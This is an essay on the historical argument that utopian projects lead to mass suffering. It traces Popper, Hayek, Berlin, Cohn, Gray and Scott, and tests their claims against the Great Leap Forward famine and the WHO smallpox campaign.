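# The historical argument against utopian projects, applied to powerful technologies and human enhancement

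## What the argument claims and where it came from

The historical argument against utopian projects is that attempts to perfect society or humanity require so much power over people that they end in mass suffering. Its modern form dates from the 1940s, when European exiles tried to explain the dictatorships they had fled. Later writers have used it against free-market reform, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and, more recently, plans for advanced artificial intelligence and for redesigning the human body and mind.

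### What counts as a utopian project

Thomas More coined the word "utopia" in 1516 as the name of an imaginary island. It puns on the Greek for "no place" and "good place", and readers still disagree about how much of the island More was recommending. Its people hold property in common and work six hours a day, but they also keep slaves and need permission to travel. In the story, their institutions come from King Utopus, who conquered the land and remade its inhabitants. The book is a harmless work of imagination, but it describes a ruler redesigning a society by force, and people have since confused imagining a utopia with imposing one.

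The argument concerns attempts by a government or revolutionary party to redesign a whole society by force, including the people in it who never asked for the change. It does not cover writers who only imagine an ideal society, as More did, or groups that found communities people can freely join and leave. A "utopian project" here means an organised attempt to bring about an ideal end state for a whole society or for humanity. "Total control" means power to impose one design on a whole population, with nobody able to correct or remove those who hold it.

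### The argument in five steps

Critics of utopia seldom lay their reasoning out in order. Reassembled, it runs roughly like this:

1. A utopian project aims at a fixed end state for everyone.
2. Reaching that state means changing most of a society's institutions together, and this takes concentrated power.
3. The planners lack the knowledge to foresee what their changes will do, and the people they plan for disagree about what a good society is.
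4. Because the end state is fixed, the planners treat failure and dissent as obstacles to overcome, when they could have treated them as information about the plan.
5. Large-scale suffering follows, partly from errors that nobody corrects and partly from the force that planners use on people who stand in the way.

Most of this argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that central planning concentrates power in a few hands, and that the resulting regime suppresses criticism, so the planners lose the feedback they need. He also argued that they excuse the misery they cause as necessary for future happiness. Popper used the term "utopian engineering" for redesigning society as a whole according to a blueprint of the ideal state. He preferred "piecemeal engineering", which addresses specific evils through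 limited reforms that people can check and reverse.

The steps are causal claims, so any of them can fail in a given case. For example, a movement can hold a fixed ideal without ever coming near power, and a wartime cabinet can hold enormous power and still lose the next election. The argument seems to depend heavily on the fourth step, because every government is normally ignorant. Governments reverse the resulting bad policies where criticism works, but can continue them for years where it doesn't. The next three sections test these steps.

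People who use the argument also disagree, often without noticing, about how strong its conclusion is. Some mean that utopian projects always end in violence, which a single peaceful case would refute. Others mean that a utopian aim raises the probability of mass violence when combined with state power. Showing this requires a comparison with states that had similar power but no utopian aim, so a list of disasters isn't enough. The most modest claim is only that the historical record is a reason for caution. That is hard to deny, but other reasons can outweigh it.

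Individual writers move between these claims. According to the encyclopedia, Popper thought that utopian engineering always has unintended consequences but only tends towards dictatorship. The claim about probability deserves the most attention because it would be informative if true and a single counterexample wouldn't refute it.

### From Burke to Berlin

Edmund Burke gave the earliest famous version of the argument in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He argued that the revolutionaries were dismantling institutions they did not understand for the sake of abstract principles, and he warned that a general would end up as master of the country. He wrote this before the Terror and well before Napoleon took power. But Burke was defending an inherited order against one revolution, and he had no general theory of utopias.

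According to an account from UCL Press, Popper kept his criticisms of Marxism private for years because he feared weakening the opposition to Hitler. He decided to publish them only after Germany occupied Austria in March 1938, by which time he was teaching in New Zealand. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) followed. His target was wider than utopianism: he attacked "historicism", the belief that history follows laws towards a knowable end, which he traced from Plato through Hegel to Marx.

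When Popper wrote these books, he regarded the Soviet experiments, or at least the early ones, as examples of *piecemeal* planning, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The full horrors were not yet widely known, and he still saw the Russian revolution as a progressive event. So he did not simply derive his theory from the Soviet record, as is usually assumed, which makes the later fit between the two more impressive. But if the inventor of the distinction between piecemeal and utopian planning misclassified the century's largest case, critics may be deciding which projects were "utopian" after they know how those projects ended.

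Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist working in London, published *The Road to Serfdom* in 1944. He argued that a central economic plan must rank everyone's needs, that free people will never agree on one ranking, and that planners will therefore have to impose it. He quoted the poet Hölderlin, who wrote that the state has become a hell because "man has tried to make it his heaven".

Isaiah Berlin added a different objection in the lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) and later essays. He argued that genuine human values such as liberty and equality conflict, so no society can fully realise all of them together, a view known as "value pluralism". If this is right, even a planner with perfect knowledge and no lust for power would fail, because the end state in the first step cannot exist.

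### The apocalypse without God

A separate line of critics traced the hope for a perfect society to religion. This idea predates Popper's books. In *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn*, a memoir of the historian, Lamont (2009) mentions that in 1938 the journalist Frederick Voigt described communism and National Socialism as two forms of secularised millenarianism.

The Israeli historian Jacob Talmon gave the thesis a historical basis in *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952), which begins with the French philosophers of the eighteenth century. In his introduction, reproduced on the forum page *Teoría política*, he distinguishes two schools of democratic thought, both of which value liberty. Liberals treat politics as trial and error and leave large parts of life outside it. The other school, which Talmon called "political Messianism", assumes a sole and exclusive truth in politics and expects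 mankind to arrive at a harmonious, perfect scheme of things. The political theorist John Dunn points out that "totalitarian democracy" at that stage did not include totalitarianism of the right.

Irving Kristol raised a good objection within months, in Commentary's *Two Varieties of Democracy* (1952). He complained that Talmon mistook the ideology for the fact. Talmon described Jacobin rule as a dictatorship of the popular masses after showing that the Jacobins' elections were rigged. The objection applies to much more than Talmon's work. If rulers profess a vision because it helps them keep power, the vision does not drive the violence, and reading their philosophers won't explain it.

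*The Pursuit of the Millennium* (Cohn 1957) drew on a much larger body of evidence. Norman Cohn had served in British intelligence in Austria at the end of the Second World War, where he read Nazi writings, listened in on captured officers and met refugees from the Soviet advance. According to Lamont, this experience convinced him that the Nazi and Soviet regimes both believed they could transform the world by eliminating a category of human beings, the Jews for the Nazis and the bourgeoisie for the Soviets. He then spent ten years studying the popular religious movements of northern and central Europe between the eleventh and sixteenth centuries.

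Cohn called a movement "millenarian" if it pictured salvation as collective (shared by the faithful as a group), terrestrial (on this earth), imminent (soon and suddenly), total (bringing perfection rather than just improvement) and miraculous (with supernatural help). His most vivid case is the German town of Münster, which the Anabaptists, radical Protestants who baptised adults, took over in 1534. Their prophet Jan Matthys banned every book except the Bible and had the rest burned in the cathedral square. His successor Jan Bockelson (John of Leyden) replaced the town council with himself and twelve Elders, who held power of life and death over some 10,000 people. The new code made lying, avarice, quarrelling and every kind of insubordination capital offences. When Bockelson introduced polygamy, part of the town rose against him. The regime executed about fifty of the rebels, and then others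 who criticised the doctrine.

All five steps seem to be present on a small scale. But an army was besieging the town, and besieged towns ration food and shoot dissenters even when no prophet leads them. Cohn accepts that the siege favoured the abolition of private property but denies that it explains the abolition, since the preacher Rothmann had praised common ownership of goods long before. He also warns that hostile clerics wrote most of the surviving sources on such movements, although he could check them against the prophets' own writings.

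Cohn's evidence also counts against the claim that such visions always end in violence. He writes that millenarian groups ranged from extreme aggression to the mildest pacifism. The Franciscan Spirituals of the thirteenth century, many of them from rich families, expected an age of prayer and voluntary poverty. The murderous movements grew among the rootless poor, in places where population was rising, industry was arriving and old social ties were breaking. On this account, a vision of total salvation raises the risk of violence when it is combined with mass insecurity.

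Cohn's comparison of medieval sects with modern totalitarian movements was the controversial part of his book. CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, an encyclopedia article, lists what he thought the sects shared with Nazism and Stalinism: belief in a chosen class or race destined to triumph, in enemies with monstrous powers and in infallible prophecy, and a refusal to accept the limits of human nature. He admitted a large difference, since the medieval movements reworked Jewish and Christian prophecy while the modern ones drew on speculation about history, biology and sociology. Even some of his admirers would have preferred the book without its last chapter. Dissent's review, *Millenarians, Totalitarians, Utopians*, placed the book in a period of "recoil from radical involvement". The subtitle of the 1961 edition mentioned the book's bearing on modern totalitarian movements. The revised edition of 1970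 dropped the phrase, though Cohn insisted in a new foreword that the argument was valid. CDAMM reports that he did eventually abandon the belief that psychoanalysis could explain social phenomena, which matters because he had diagnosed the followers of Hitler and Lenin with something like a "paranoiac delusion".

John Gray's *Black Mass* (2007) is the boldest statement of the idea. The excerpt published by Macmillan begins, "Modern politics is a chapter in the history of religion". Gray, a British political philosopher, argues that the first Christians expected an imminent End-Time in which God would abolish evil, and that medieval mass movements kept the expectation alive. As Christianity declined, he says, the hope passed to human action, and Jacobins, Bolsheviks and Nazis tried to bring about by force what believers had left to God. He places the neoconservatives who planned the Iraq war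 in the same tradition, along with liberals who believe in gradual progress. Behrent (2007), in *Mugged by Reality—Again*, observes that this genealogy was "old hat" by then; the novelty lay in using it against liberalism, which Talmon's generation had regarded as the cure. Behrent also doubts that the Iraq war fits, because a dominant state removing threats may just be practising power politics, the same kind of objection Kristol had made fifty-five years earlier.

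The review of *Black Mass* in the London Review of Books separates two claims that Gray treats as one: that the idea of progress came from apocalyptic religion, and that all theories of progress are unfounded. The second doesn't follow from the first, because many useful concepts, including sovereignty, also have religious origins.

Scholars dispute this ancestry. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that belief in progress is Christian hope in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied that Christian theology expects an event to break into history from outside, whereas progress extrapolates from the present. He suggested astronomy as a likelier source, since its results depend on observations gathered over centuries. He also distinguished three ways secular thought can come to look religious. It may inherit a religious idea, fill a position that religion left vacant with an idea of its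 own, or just keep using religious words. Only inheritance would support Gray's causal claim, and a shared structure is not enough to establish it. The three cases are also easy to confuse. Revolutionary communism matches four of the five marks in Cohn's definition, and whether "the laws of history" can stand in for the fifth, the miraculous, depends on whether a substitute counts as a descendant.

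Gray's argument also covers too many views. Grayling (2007) accuses him of stretching "religion" to mean any outlook at all, and answers Gray's attack on gradual reformers by saying that "meliorism is not perfectibilism". Someone who wants better dentistry and fairer courts has no end state in mind, so the first of the five steps doesn't apply to them.

None of the five steps mentions religion, and they would stand even if Gray's history were wrong. His history would not be enough to establish the argument even if it were right. Gray concedes, in a passage quoted in the blog post *John Gray, Black Mass* (2011), that belief in a goal of history does not produce mass terror by itself. Cohn and Gray do add a second explanation of how utopian projects lead to killing. Popper's planners do harm because they are ignorant and nobody can stop them, whereas Cohn's prophets kill on purpose because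 they think a certain kind of person is keeping the new world from arriving.

### Four terms for the modern targets

Gray has since applied the argument to technology. According to The Spectator, his *Seven Types of Atheism* includes a chapter on science taking over from religion that ranges from Mesmerism to transhumanism. Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human biological limits, such as ageing or the present range of intelligence.

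Other critics target longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists worry especially about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many of them think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in all domains, could cause such a catastrophe. Some also think it could be used to create a far better world.

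## How plans for a whole society fail through missing knowledge

Popper's central objection to utopian engineering was that a government that changes a whole society at once cannot tell which of its measures helped and which did harm, so it cannot correct its mistakes. He made this argument in chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* and in *The Poverty of Historicism*. Much of the same wording appears in a 1940 lecture, which the software blogger leontrolski reproduces in full in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022).

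### Changing one thing at a time

Popper's examples of piecemeal reform include health insurance, arbitration courts and changes to education. Suppose a government introduces unemployment insurance and leaves its other institutions alone. It writes down what it expects to happen and compares this with the results two years later. If people stay out of work longer than expected, the insurance is the most likely cause, because not much else has changed. The government can pay benefits for a shorter period and check again. If adjustments don't fix the scheme, parliament can repeal it, and the country will have lost some money.

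Suppose the government also takes over the farms, fixes wages, closes private shops and rewrites the school curriculum within the same two years. If food output then falls, the cause may be the new farms, the fixed wages, the loss of the shops where farmers bought their tools, or two of these together. If a government can adopt or leave out each of ten measures, there are 1,024 possible packages, and this government has seen the results of only two, the old one and the new one. It can't easily repeal a single measure as a test, because the others now depend on it. Popper's piecemeal engineer avoids reforms so large that he cannot "disentangle causes and effects" (quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*).

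Popper thought that planners who lack the knowledge they need end up improvising, patching each unintended consequence as it appears. He called this "unplanned planning" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Many of these consequences arise because people don't behave as the design of an institution requires, a problem he called the human factor. A utopian planner is then tempted to change people to fit the design.

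The 1940 lecture adds two reasons why such a government stops listening. Some complaints about so large an upheaval are bound to be unreasonable, and a planner who suppresses those also suppresses the reasonable ones. People who have made large sacrifices for a blueprint also become attached to it, and powerful interests come to depend on its success.

Popper anticipated the objection that only large experiments can teach anything about large changes. He agreed that an isolated socialist village would tell a government little about socialism in a modern economy. But he argued that a new tax or penal law is also an experiment, and it takes place within ordinary society. He said engineers can design an entire factory on paper only because earlier engineers made their mistakes on smaller parts of older factories.

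Popper wrote that we "cannot possess" the knowledge needed for large-scale planning because we have too little experience of it. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, points out that this reason supports only the weaker claim that we don't have the knowledge yet, since people could go and get the experience. Alexander still thinks Popper was probably right, because the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. But the Soviet government also punished people who brought it bad news, so we can't tell from its failure whether the knowledge was unobtainable or whether the government had made itself unable to receive it.

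### Knowledge that planners cannot collect

Hayek (1945) gave a reason to think the problem would remain even if the planner were honest and patient. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* separates scientific knowledge, which a committee of experts might well gather, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are leaving half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is idle and which of his workers could do a harder job. Each of these facts is trivial, and most are out of date within days, but production depends on millions of them.

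Hayek argued that having everyone report to a central planner would not supply the missing knowledge, because the reports have to take the form of statistics, and statisticians produce those by ignoring small differences. A table treats two tonnes of wheat as identical even if one of them is damp and a hundred miles from a railway, yet the decision may depend on that difference. Faster computers, or AI, would not help much if they worked from the same tables.

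Prices let people act on such facts without collecting them. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes somewhere, or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and users economise on tin without knowing why. Makers of substitutes then adjust, and so do the makers of substitutes for those. A government that abolishes prices has to send this information some other way.

Drawing on a BBC documentary, Alexander describes how Soviet planners predicted the number of deaths in a district and ordered that many coffins. If 800 people died and the plan called for 1,000 coffins, the workshop still made the extra 200. Planners also judged factories by the weight of material they used, so sofas grew larger and chandeliers grew heavier, until Khrushchev complained in 1957 that the chandeliers might pull down the ceilings. The chandelier makers knew the lamps were too heavy but had no reason to act on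 that knowledge.

Hayek's case for markets also has a gap. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness* points out that in the standard mathematical model of a market economy, prices are certain to balance supply and demand only if there is a market for every good in every possible future circumstance. No real economy has all of these markets. So Hayek's argument is best read as the comparative claim that prices carry some local knowledge that a central plan loses. It doesn't imply that markets get the answer right.

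The political scientist James C. Scott extended the point beyond economics in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He opens with the foresters of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, who replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species because rows are easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second did much worse because the soil had become less fertile. The foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept it fertile, and had no record of either because neither was sold.

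Scott argued that the worst state-made disasters need four conditions together:

1. Administrators simplify nature and society so that they can count, tax and manage them.
2. Rulers hold a "high-modernist" ideology, an overconfident belief that science entitles them to redesign social life.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

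Scott regarded the first condition as ordinary and often useful, since a state needs a census to run a vaccination campaign. The second supplies the ambition, and the third and fourth remove the obstacles. He drew these conditions from cases he had picked because they went badly, so the conditions describe what disasters have in common. To learn how often they lead to disaster, we would also have to count the times all four were present and nothing terrible happened. But the differences in severity among his cases fit the theory. In the 1970s Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages, using a good deal of force, and harvests were poor. Its state was much weaker than Stalin's or Mao's, many peasants evaded the scheme, and far fewer people died than after collectivisation in the Soviet Union or China.

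### The Great Leap Forward

China's Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong launched in 1958, meets all four of Scott's conditions. It also changed many parts of economic and daily life at once. In 1957 Mao had announced that China would overtake Britain in steel within fifteen years. The party then set a steel target for 1958 of 10.7 million tonnes, double the previous year's output. Within months it merged some 740,000 farming co-operatives into about 26,000 "people's communes", which took over private plots, livestock and tools and fed peasants in communal canteens. Officials ordered peasants to plough very deep and plant seedlings very close together, and sent tens of millions of them to build dams or smelt steel in small furnaces during the autumn harvest.

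The weather in China was good in 1958, and the crop may have been slightly larger than in 1957, although a lot of it rotted in the fields. Counties competed to report record yields, because high figures brought praise and low ones brought suspicion. The government claimed a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but its own later statistics put the figure at about 200 million.

The state bought grain from the communes under compulsory quotas, which it based on what it believed they could produce. According to the official figures released after Mao's death, it took about a quarter of the harvest in 1957. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state took nearly 40 per cent. It later sold some of this grain back to the countryside. The rest fed the cities, filled state granaries and paid for imported machinery. China exported more than 4 million tonnes of grain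 in 1959, when peasants were already starving.

When a commune failed to deliver its grain quota, the leadership could conclude either that the grain did not exist or that the peasants had hidden it. In early 1959 Mao endorsed reports that they were hiding it. Local officials searched houses and beat people to make them reveal their stores. After that, the leadership treated a report of shortage as evidence of theft, and an official who passed it on looked like an accomplice.

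Mao might have corrected the plan in 1959. That spring he lowered some targets and told local cadres to report honestly. In July, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai sent him a private letter criticising the exaggerated reports and the waste in the steel campaign. Mao circulated the letter, denounced Peng and dismissed him. The party then punished more than three million people across the country as "right opportunists", and local leaders raised their targets again. The famine killed more people in 1960 than in any other year.

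Estimates of the deaths range from about 16.5 million to 45 million. The lowest figures rely on the official death registers, which missed many people because registration broke down in the places with the most deaths. Demographers who correct for this using later censuses and fertility surveys have generally arrived at between 23 and 30 million. The historian Cao Shuji obtained about 32 million from local gazetteers. Using party archives, the journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. The estimates also depend on the "normal" death rate that researchers subtract, since a lower one gives more excess deaths. Some popular figures also include the children whom starving women never conceived, although these are not deaths.

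The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared studied how the procurement system distributed this hunger in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015). They calculated that the countryside kept enough food in 1959 to avoid mass starvation if everyone had received an equal share. Since the total harvest therefore cannot explain the famine, they compared regions. In normal years, regions that grew more grain per person had lower death rates, but during the famine they had higher ones. Because officials had falsified so many records, the economists checked this finding with evidence that officials could not easily have faked. They measured the famine's severity in each county by the number of survivors from each birth year in the 1990 census, and predicted harvests from natural conditions such as weather.

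Their explanation is that the state took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust its quotas to the current harvest. Suppose two counties normally grow 300 and 500 kilograms of grain per person. The state plans to leave each county 250 per person, so it orders 50 from the first and 250 from the second. Then both harvests fall by 15 per cent, to 255 and 425. If the state still collects the amounts it ordered, the poorer county keeps 205 kilograms per person and the richer one keeps 175. In general a county keeps *r* − *d* × *y* per person, where *r* is the intended ration, *d* the proportional fall in the harvest and *y* the county's normal output per person, so when harvests fall by the same proportion everywhere, the counties that normally grow more grain are left with less.

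Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that this mechanism accounts for roughly a third to two-fifths of the famine deaths. This is good evidence for Hayek, because the government in the example causes deaths by acting on last year's information, without anyone lying or wanting people to starve. But most of the deaths remain, and ignorance explains them less well. James Kung and Shuo Chen found in 2011 that provincial leaders who were alternate members of the party's Central Committee, one promotion short of full membership, took more grain than leaders who were already full members. Dikötter estimates that at least 2.5 million of the victims died from beatings, torture or summary execution, which a slow-to-adjust quota doesn't explain.

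### Was it scale, the blueprint or silence?

Large programmes can succeed, so scale alone does not explain why plans for a whole society fail. The World Health Organization's intensified campaign against smallpox began in 1967, when the disease was killing perhaps two million people a year. The campaign covered dozens of countries and had a fixed goal of no cases anywhere. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

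Much of the knowledge this campaign needed was the kind Hayek accepted that experts could hold. A vaccine works much the same way in Bihar as in Brazil. Finding cases required local knowledge, and the organisers actively sought bad news. They collected weekly counts and eventually paid rewards to people who reported an outbreak. They also changed the plan, which was originally to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of each population. When the American doctor William Foege ran short of vaccine in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, he vaccinated only around known outbreaks, and the disease stopped spreading. The campaign adopted his method. In the final years, some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

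The same organisation began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up on worldwide eradication in 1969. Donald Henderson, who led the smallpox programme, blamed part of that failure on a rigid manual that every country had to follow and on the neglect of research. The comparison is imperfect because malaria is much harder to eradicate. But the two campaigns were similar in size and had equally fixed goals, and the more flexible one succeeded. The malaria campaign's failure was also survivable, because the organisers could admit it and stop.

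Popper might have accepted all this. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on his essay, reports that he set no limit on the scope of piecemeal reform, which could even change a country's constitution or class structure. On that account, the piecemeal engineer differs from the utopian one in being cautious and prepared for surprises. But in the 1940 lecture he recommends changing one institution at a time, and critics have mostly attacked this version of his view.

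One complaint against Popper is that he applied a laboratory ideal to politics. Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, discusses the philosopher Gürol Irzik, who reads Popper as telling reformers to change as few things as possible by as little as possible. Afisi and Irzik object that countries such as Turkey or Nigeria have too many urgent problems to reform this slowly. Afisi adds that social scientists can study several changes at once. They can assign a policy to some groups at random and compare them with the rest, or use regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of each of several factors.

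This improves on Popper, as research separating some of the causes of the Great Leap's failure shows. Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang estimated in 2005 that diverting labour and other resources from farming caused about a third of the collapse in grain output, and that procurement so heavy it left peasants too weak to work caused somewhat more than a quarter. But such methods depend on differences in how places were treated, which a uniform national plan eliminates, and on honest records, which a frightened bureaucracy does not keep. These estimates took more than forty years to produce and used census data and statistics that nobody could have published in 1959.

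Alexander objects instead that Popper offers a false choice between fixing single problems and rebuilding everything. Some problems are so entangled that a reformer has to tackle them together. Alexander compares society to a climber who only walks uphill and so stops at the top of the nearest hill. To reach a higher peak, the climber has to go down first. Alexander's examples are Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after 1945, which both changed many institutions together and had wide public support.

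Roosevelt's and Attlee's reforms are good examples, but the Great Leap Forward shows why the metaphor is worrying. A planner who expects things to get worse before they get better has a reason to ignore evidence that he is wrong. Roosevelt and Attlee could not ignore such evidence for long, because the courts struck down parts of the New Deal and voters removed Attlee in 1951. These cases therefore support large reforms in countries where someone outside the government can stop them.

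Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, goes further, arguing that the distinction between piecemeal and utopian engineering is hard to maintain. Engineering can help a government reach a goal but not choose one, and Popper's strict separation of facts from decisions leaves him no rational way to discuss goals. Popper's partial answer was that people agree more easily about evils than about ideals. That works well for famine, which the Chinese leaders also counted as a failure, but much less well for disputes such as how much inequality a society should accept.

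Scott did not blame governments alone. He wrote that large-scale capitalism simplifies and standardises as much as the state does, but that capitalists' simplifications have to be profitable. A timber company can plant the same rows of spruce as a Prussian forester. A bankrupt company usually stops, which limits the damage to its own workers and customers, but prices don't reflect losses that nobody has to pay for, such as ruined soil downstream. Simplification alone is not enough to cause a famine, since it is far more common than famine is.

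The third problem, the silencing of error reports, seems to me the most important in the Chinese case. Popper combined two failures that were separate in China. One is that the planner cannot tell which measure caused the harm. The other is that he doesn't hear about the harm, or refuses to believe it. To stop the famine, Mao needed to know that people were starving and then to leave them their grain, but he did not need to know whether deep ploughing, the canteens or the steel furnaces had done more damage. When the leadership finally cut procurement, imported grain and let the canteens close in 1961, deaths fell quickly, well before anyone had a good theory of what had gone wrong.

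The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument by comparison with India. India was also poor and had five-year plans, but it had opposition parties and newspapers that reported hunger, and it had no famine on this scale after independence. Sen added that India's press was much worse at drawing attention to ordinary malnutrition, which killed enormous numbers of people more slowly. Elections and newspapers seem to correct sudden, visible errors better than chronic ones. Shearmur (2023) complains that *The Open Society* says too little about institutions, and the details of institutions matter in this case.

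Useful criticism can also occur without democracy. From 1978 some districts in Anhui province let households farm their own plots again. Harvests rose, and the party, which had at first forbidden the practice, extended it to the whole country. The party was still a dictatorship, but it had begun to let local results change national policy. In 1987 three Chinese scholars told a conference in Wuhan that their leaders had abandoned utopian engineering for piecemeal engineering. The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement* notes that they tactfully left out what Popper had said about closed societies.

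The blueprint still matters because it affects whether rulers want to hear bad news. Peng's letter accepted the aims of the Great Leap and criticised how officials were carrying it out, but Mao treated it as an attack on the party line. Historians disagree about how much Mao was defending the programme and how much he was removing a rival. The leadership had been told about the false reports and the waste by the end of the Lushan meeting, and it then punished people who kept mentioning them.

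## How a fixed ideal leads to coercion without limit

Mao may have punished Peng partly to protect his own position. Popper thought that a ruler committed to a fixed ideal would end up silencing people even without that motive. He set out his reasons in *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in June 1947.

### Popper's argument, premise by premise

Popper starts from an idea that sounds like common sense. Acting rationally means choosing suitable means to an end, so a government should first decide what kind of society it ultimately wants, and only then choose its policies. Popper called this view utopianism. His argument that it leads to violence has four premises:

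1. People hold different ultimate ends.
2. Science cannot show which end is right, and argument will not always bring people to agree on one.
3. A plan for an ideal society needs a single end, so its supporters must win over or crush anyone who holds a rival one.
4. The plan takes so long that people's ideas about the ideal will change along the way, and it fails if its end changes with them.

He concludes that utopian planners will use violence to keep the end fixed.

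The second premise is weaker than it may look. Popper thought people could reason about ends, and he was himself arguing against utopian ones. But he held that physics cannot tell a scientist whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb, and that arguments work only on people who are willing to listen.

The third premise overlooks some peaceful ways to handle disagreement. Popper wrote that a disagreement that has to be settled can, in the main, be settled only by argument or violence, or by compromise where interests clash. But people who can't agree often vote, and the losers accept the result without having changed their minds. People who disagree can also live apart. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1974 that the best utopia would be a framework in which people form their own communities and may leave them.

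Popper's fourth premise partly closes this gap, because a vote settles a question only until the next vote. Suppose an ideal society would take sixty years to build in a country that holds an election every five years. The plan would have to survive twelve elections. If it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all twelve would be about 28 per cent. Planners who care about the ideal above all else would then have a strong reason to stop holding real elections.

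If the plan has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each election, however, its chance of surviving all twelve is about 89 per cent, so the argument depends on how much people agree. People sometimes agree for decades. The Dutch parliament voted in 1918 to close off the Zuiderzee, a large inlet of the North Sea, and turn part of it into farmland. Work continued into the 1970s under many governments, none of which had to suppress the project's opponents. Popper was wrong to suggest that violence is the only way to keep an aim constant. But land reclamation is a much narrower aim than an ideal society, and it is hard to find a plan for a whole society that has kept this much support through free elections for so long.

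Planners could also let their ultimate aim change. *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism*, a blog essay, points out that some utopian thinkers have no blueprint and expect each improvement to reveal a further one. Popper feared that a society which kept changing its ultimate aim would move in circles, since steps towards the old aim might lead away from the new one. That can happen with steps that serve only one aim, such as building a capital for a state that later breaks up. But other steps stay useful when the aim changes. A country that teaches everyone to read for the sake of socialism still has a literate population if it later abandons socialism.

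Popper uses the word "violence" to cover propaganda and the suppression of criticism as well as killing. The same blog essay objects that a regime might shape opinion so thoroughly that nobody dissented. Such a regime would be bad because of what it did to freedom of thought, even if it never hurt anyone. The wide definition also makes the theory too easy to confirm, since almost every government uses propaganda. A fair historical test should count deaths and imprisonment separately from propaganda and the suppression of criticism.

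### Why the censor also stops ordinary complaints

In principle, a ruler could forbid criticism of the ideal and still welcome reports that something has gone wrong, but this is difficult in practice. Suppose the planners are draining a marsh to build a model city, and the fishermen downstream report that the fish have died. The fishermen aren't criticizing the ideal, but they have given people a reason to doubt that the city is worth building. An official whose job is to prevent such doubts is safer if he stops the report, because his superiors may punish him for passing it on and will probably never find out about the fish if he doesn't.

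Popper adds that the planners must present themselves as wise enough to choose the goal for everyone, including future generations. Any serious mistake then weakens their claim to rule. A democratic minister can admit to a bad harvest and blame the previous government, but a party that claims to understand the direction of history risks more of its authority by admitting failure.

### Reducing misery is an end too

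Popper preferred to tackle specific evils partly because people who suffer from them can describe them, whereas we know ideal societies only from "the dreams of our poets and prophets". He wanted a minimum income for everybody, and saw no reason why an international court and police force could not suppress aggression between states. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also thought that we have a direct moral reason to help people who are suffering, but no similar reason to make a contented person happier.

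People don't always agree about evils, as disputes over inequality show. According to the blog essay, how they rank evils also changes over time. Bullying and sexual harassment, for example, would not have appeared on a list of society's great problems in the 1940s.

The larger problem is that reducing misery is itself an ultimate end, and a ruler could pursue it without limit. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly. If the only aim is to minimise suffering, the ruler ought to use it, because it would prevent all future suffering. Popper offered his principle as a guide for public policy and would have rejected this conclusion. He could do so by appealing to another demand in his essay, that everyone have the right to arrange his own life as far as this is compatible with the equal rights of others.

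That right provides much of the protection. A government that respects it may not shoot dissenters, whether to bring about paradise or to end poverty. Rights can therefore limit a government's means whatever its ends, and a government with a utopian aim could in theory respect them. But a ruler who sincerely believes in the ideal will be tempted to treat rights as another obstacle, so rights protect people only if a court, a parliament or an electorate can enforce them against him.

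### Berlin's objection to the end itself

Popper's argument would be much weaker if everyone came to want the same ideal society, but Berlin's would not. Berlin (1988), in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, argued that even a single person's values conflict. Strict justice and mercy are both genuine values, but a judge who shows a guilty defendant more mercy must apply less strict justice. Likewise, "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". He concluded that a society in which all good things exist together is "conceptually incoherent", a stronger claim than that we can't reach it.

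The difference matters because we can move closer to a goal that we cannot reach. No clock is perfectly accurate, but clockmakers know what a more accurate clock would be. If Berlin is right, perfect justice and perfect mercy cannot be combined, so we cannot move closer to a society that has both. The people who were killed for that final harmony would then have died for something that could not exist.

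Defenders of revolutionary violence used to say that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous* (Maden, 2023) quotes Berlin's reply that the eggs are broken "and the habit of breaking them grows", but nobody can see the omelette. In Berlin's image, people certainly die for a benefit that is only promised. The killing also has no natural end, because if a perfect society is impossible, no actual society will ever meet the ideal. A ruler can always explain the shortfall by saying that there has not yet been enough killing.

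Berlin took the first point from Alexander Herzen, a Russian radical who wrote after the failed revolutions of 1848. Herzen asked whether living people should serve as caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a building, supporting a floor for others to dance on some day. He thought a goal had to be closer, "at the very least the laborer's wage". Berlin added that each generation's solutions create new problems for its children, so even a society that had solved all its present problems would not stay free of problems.

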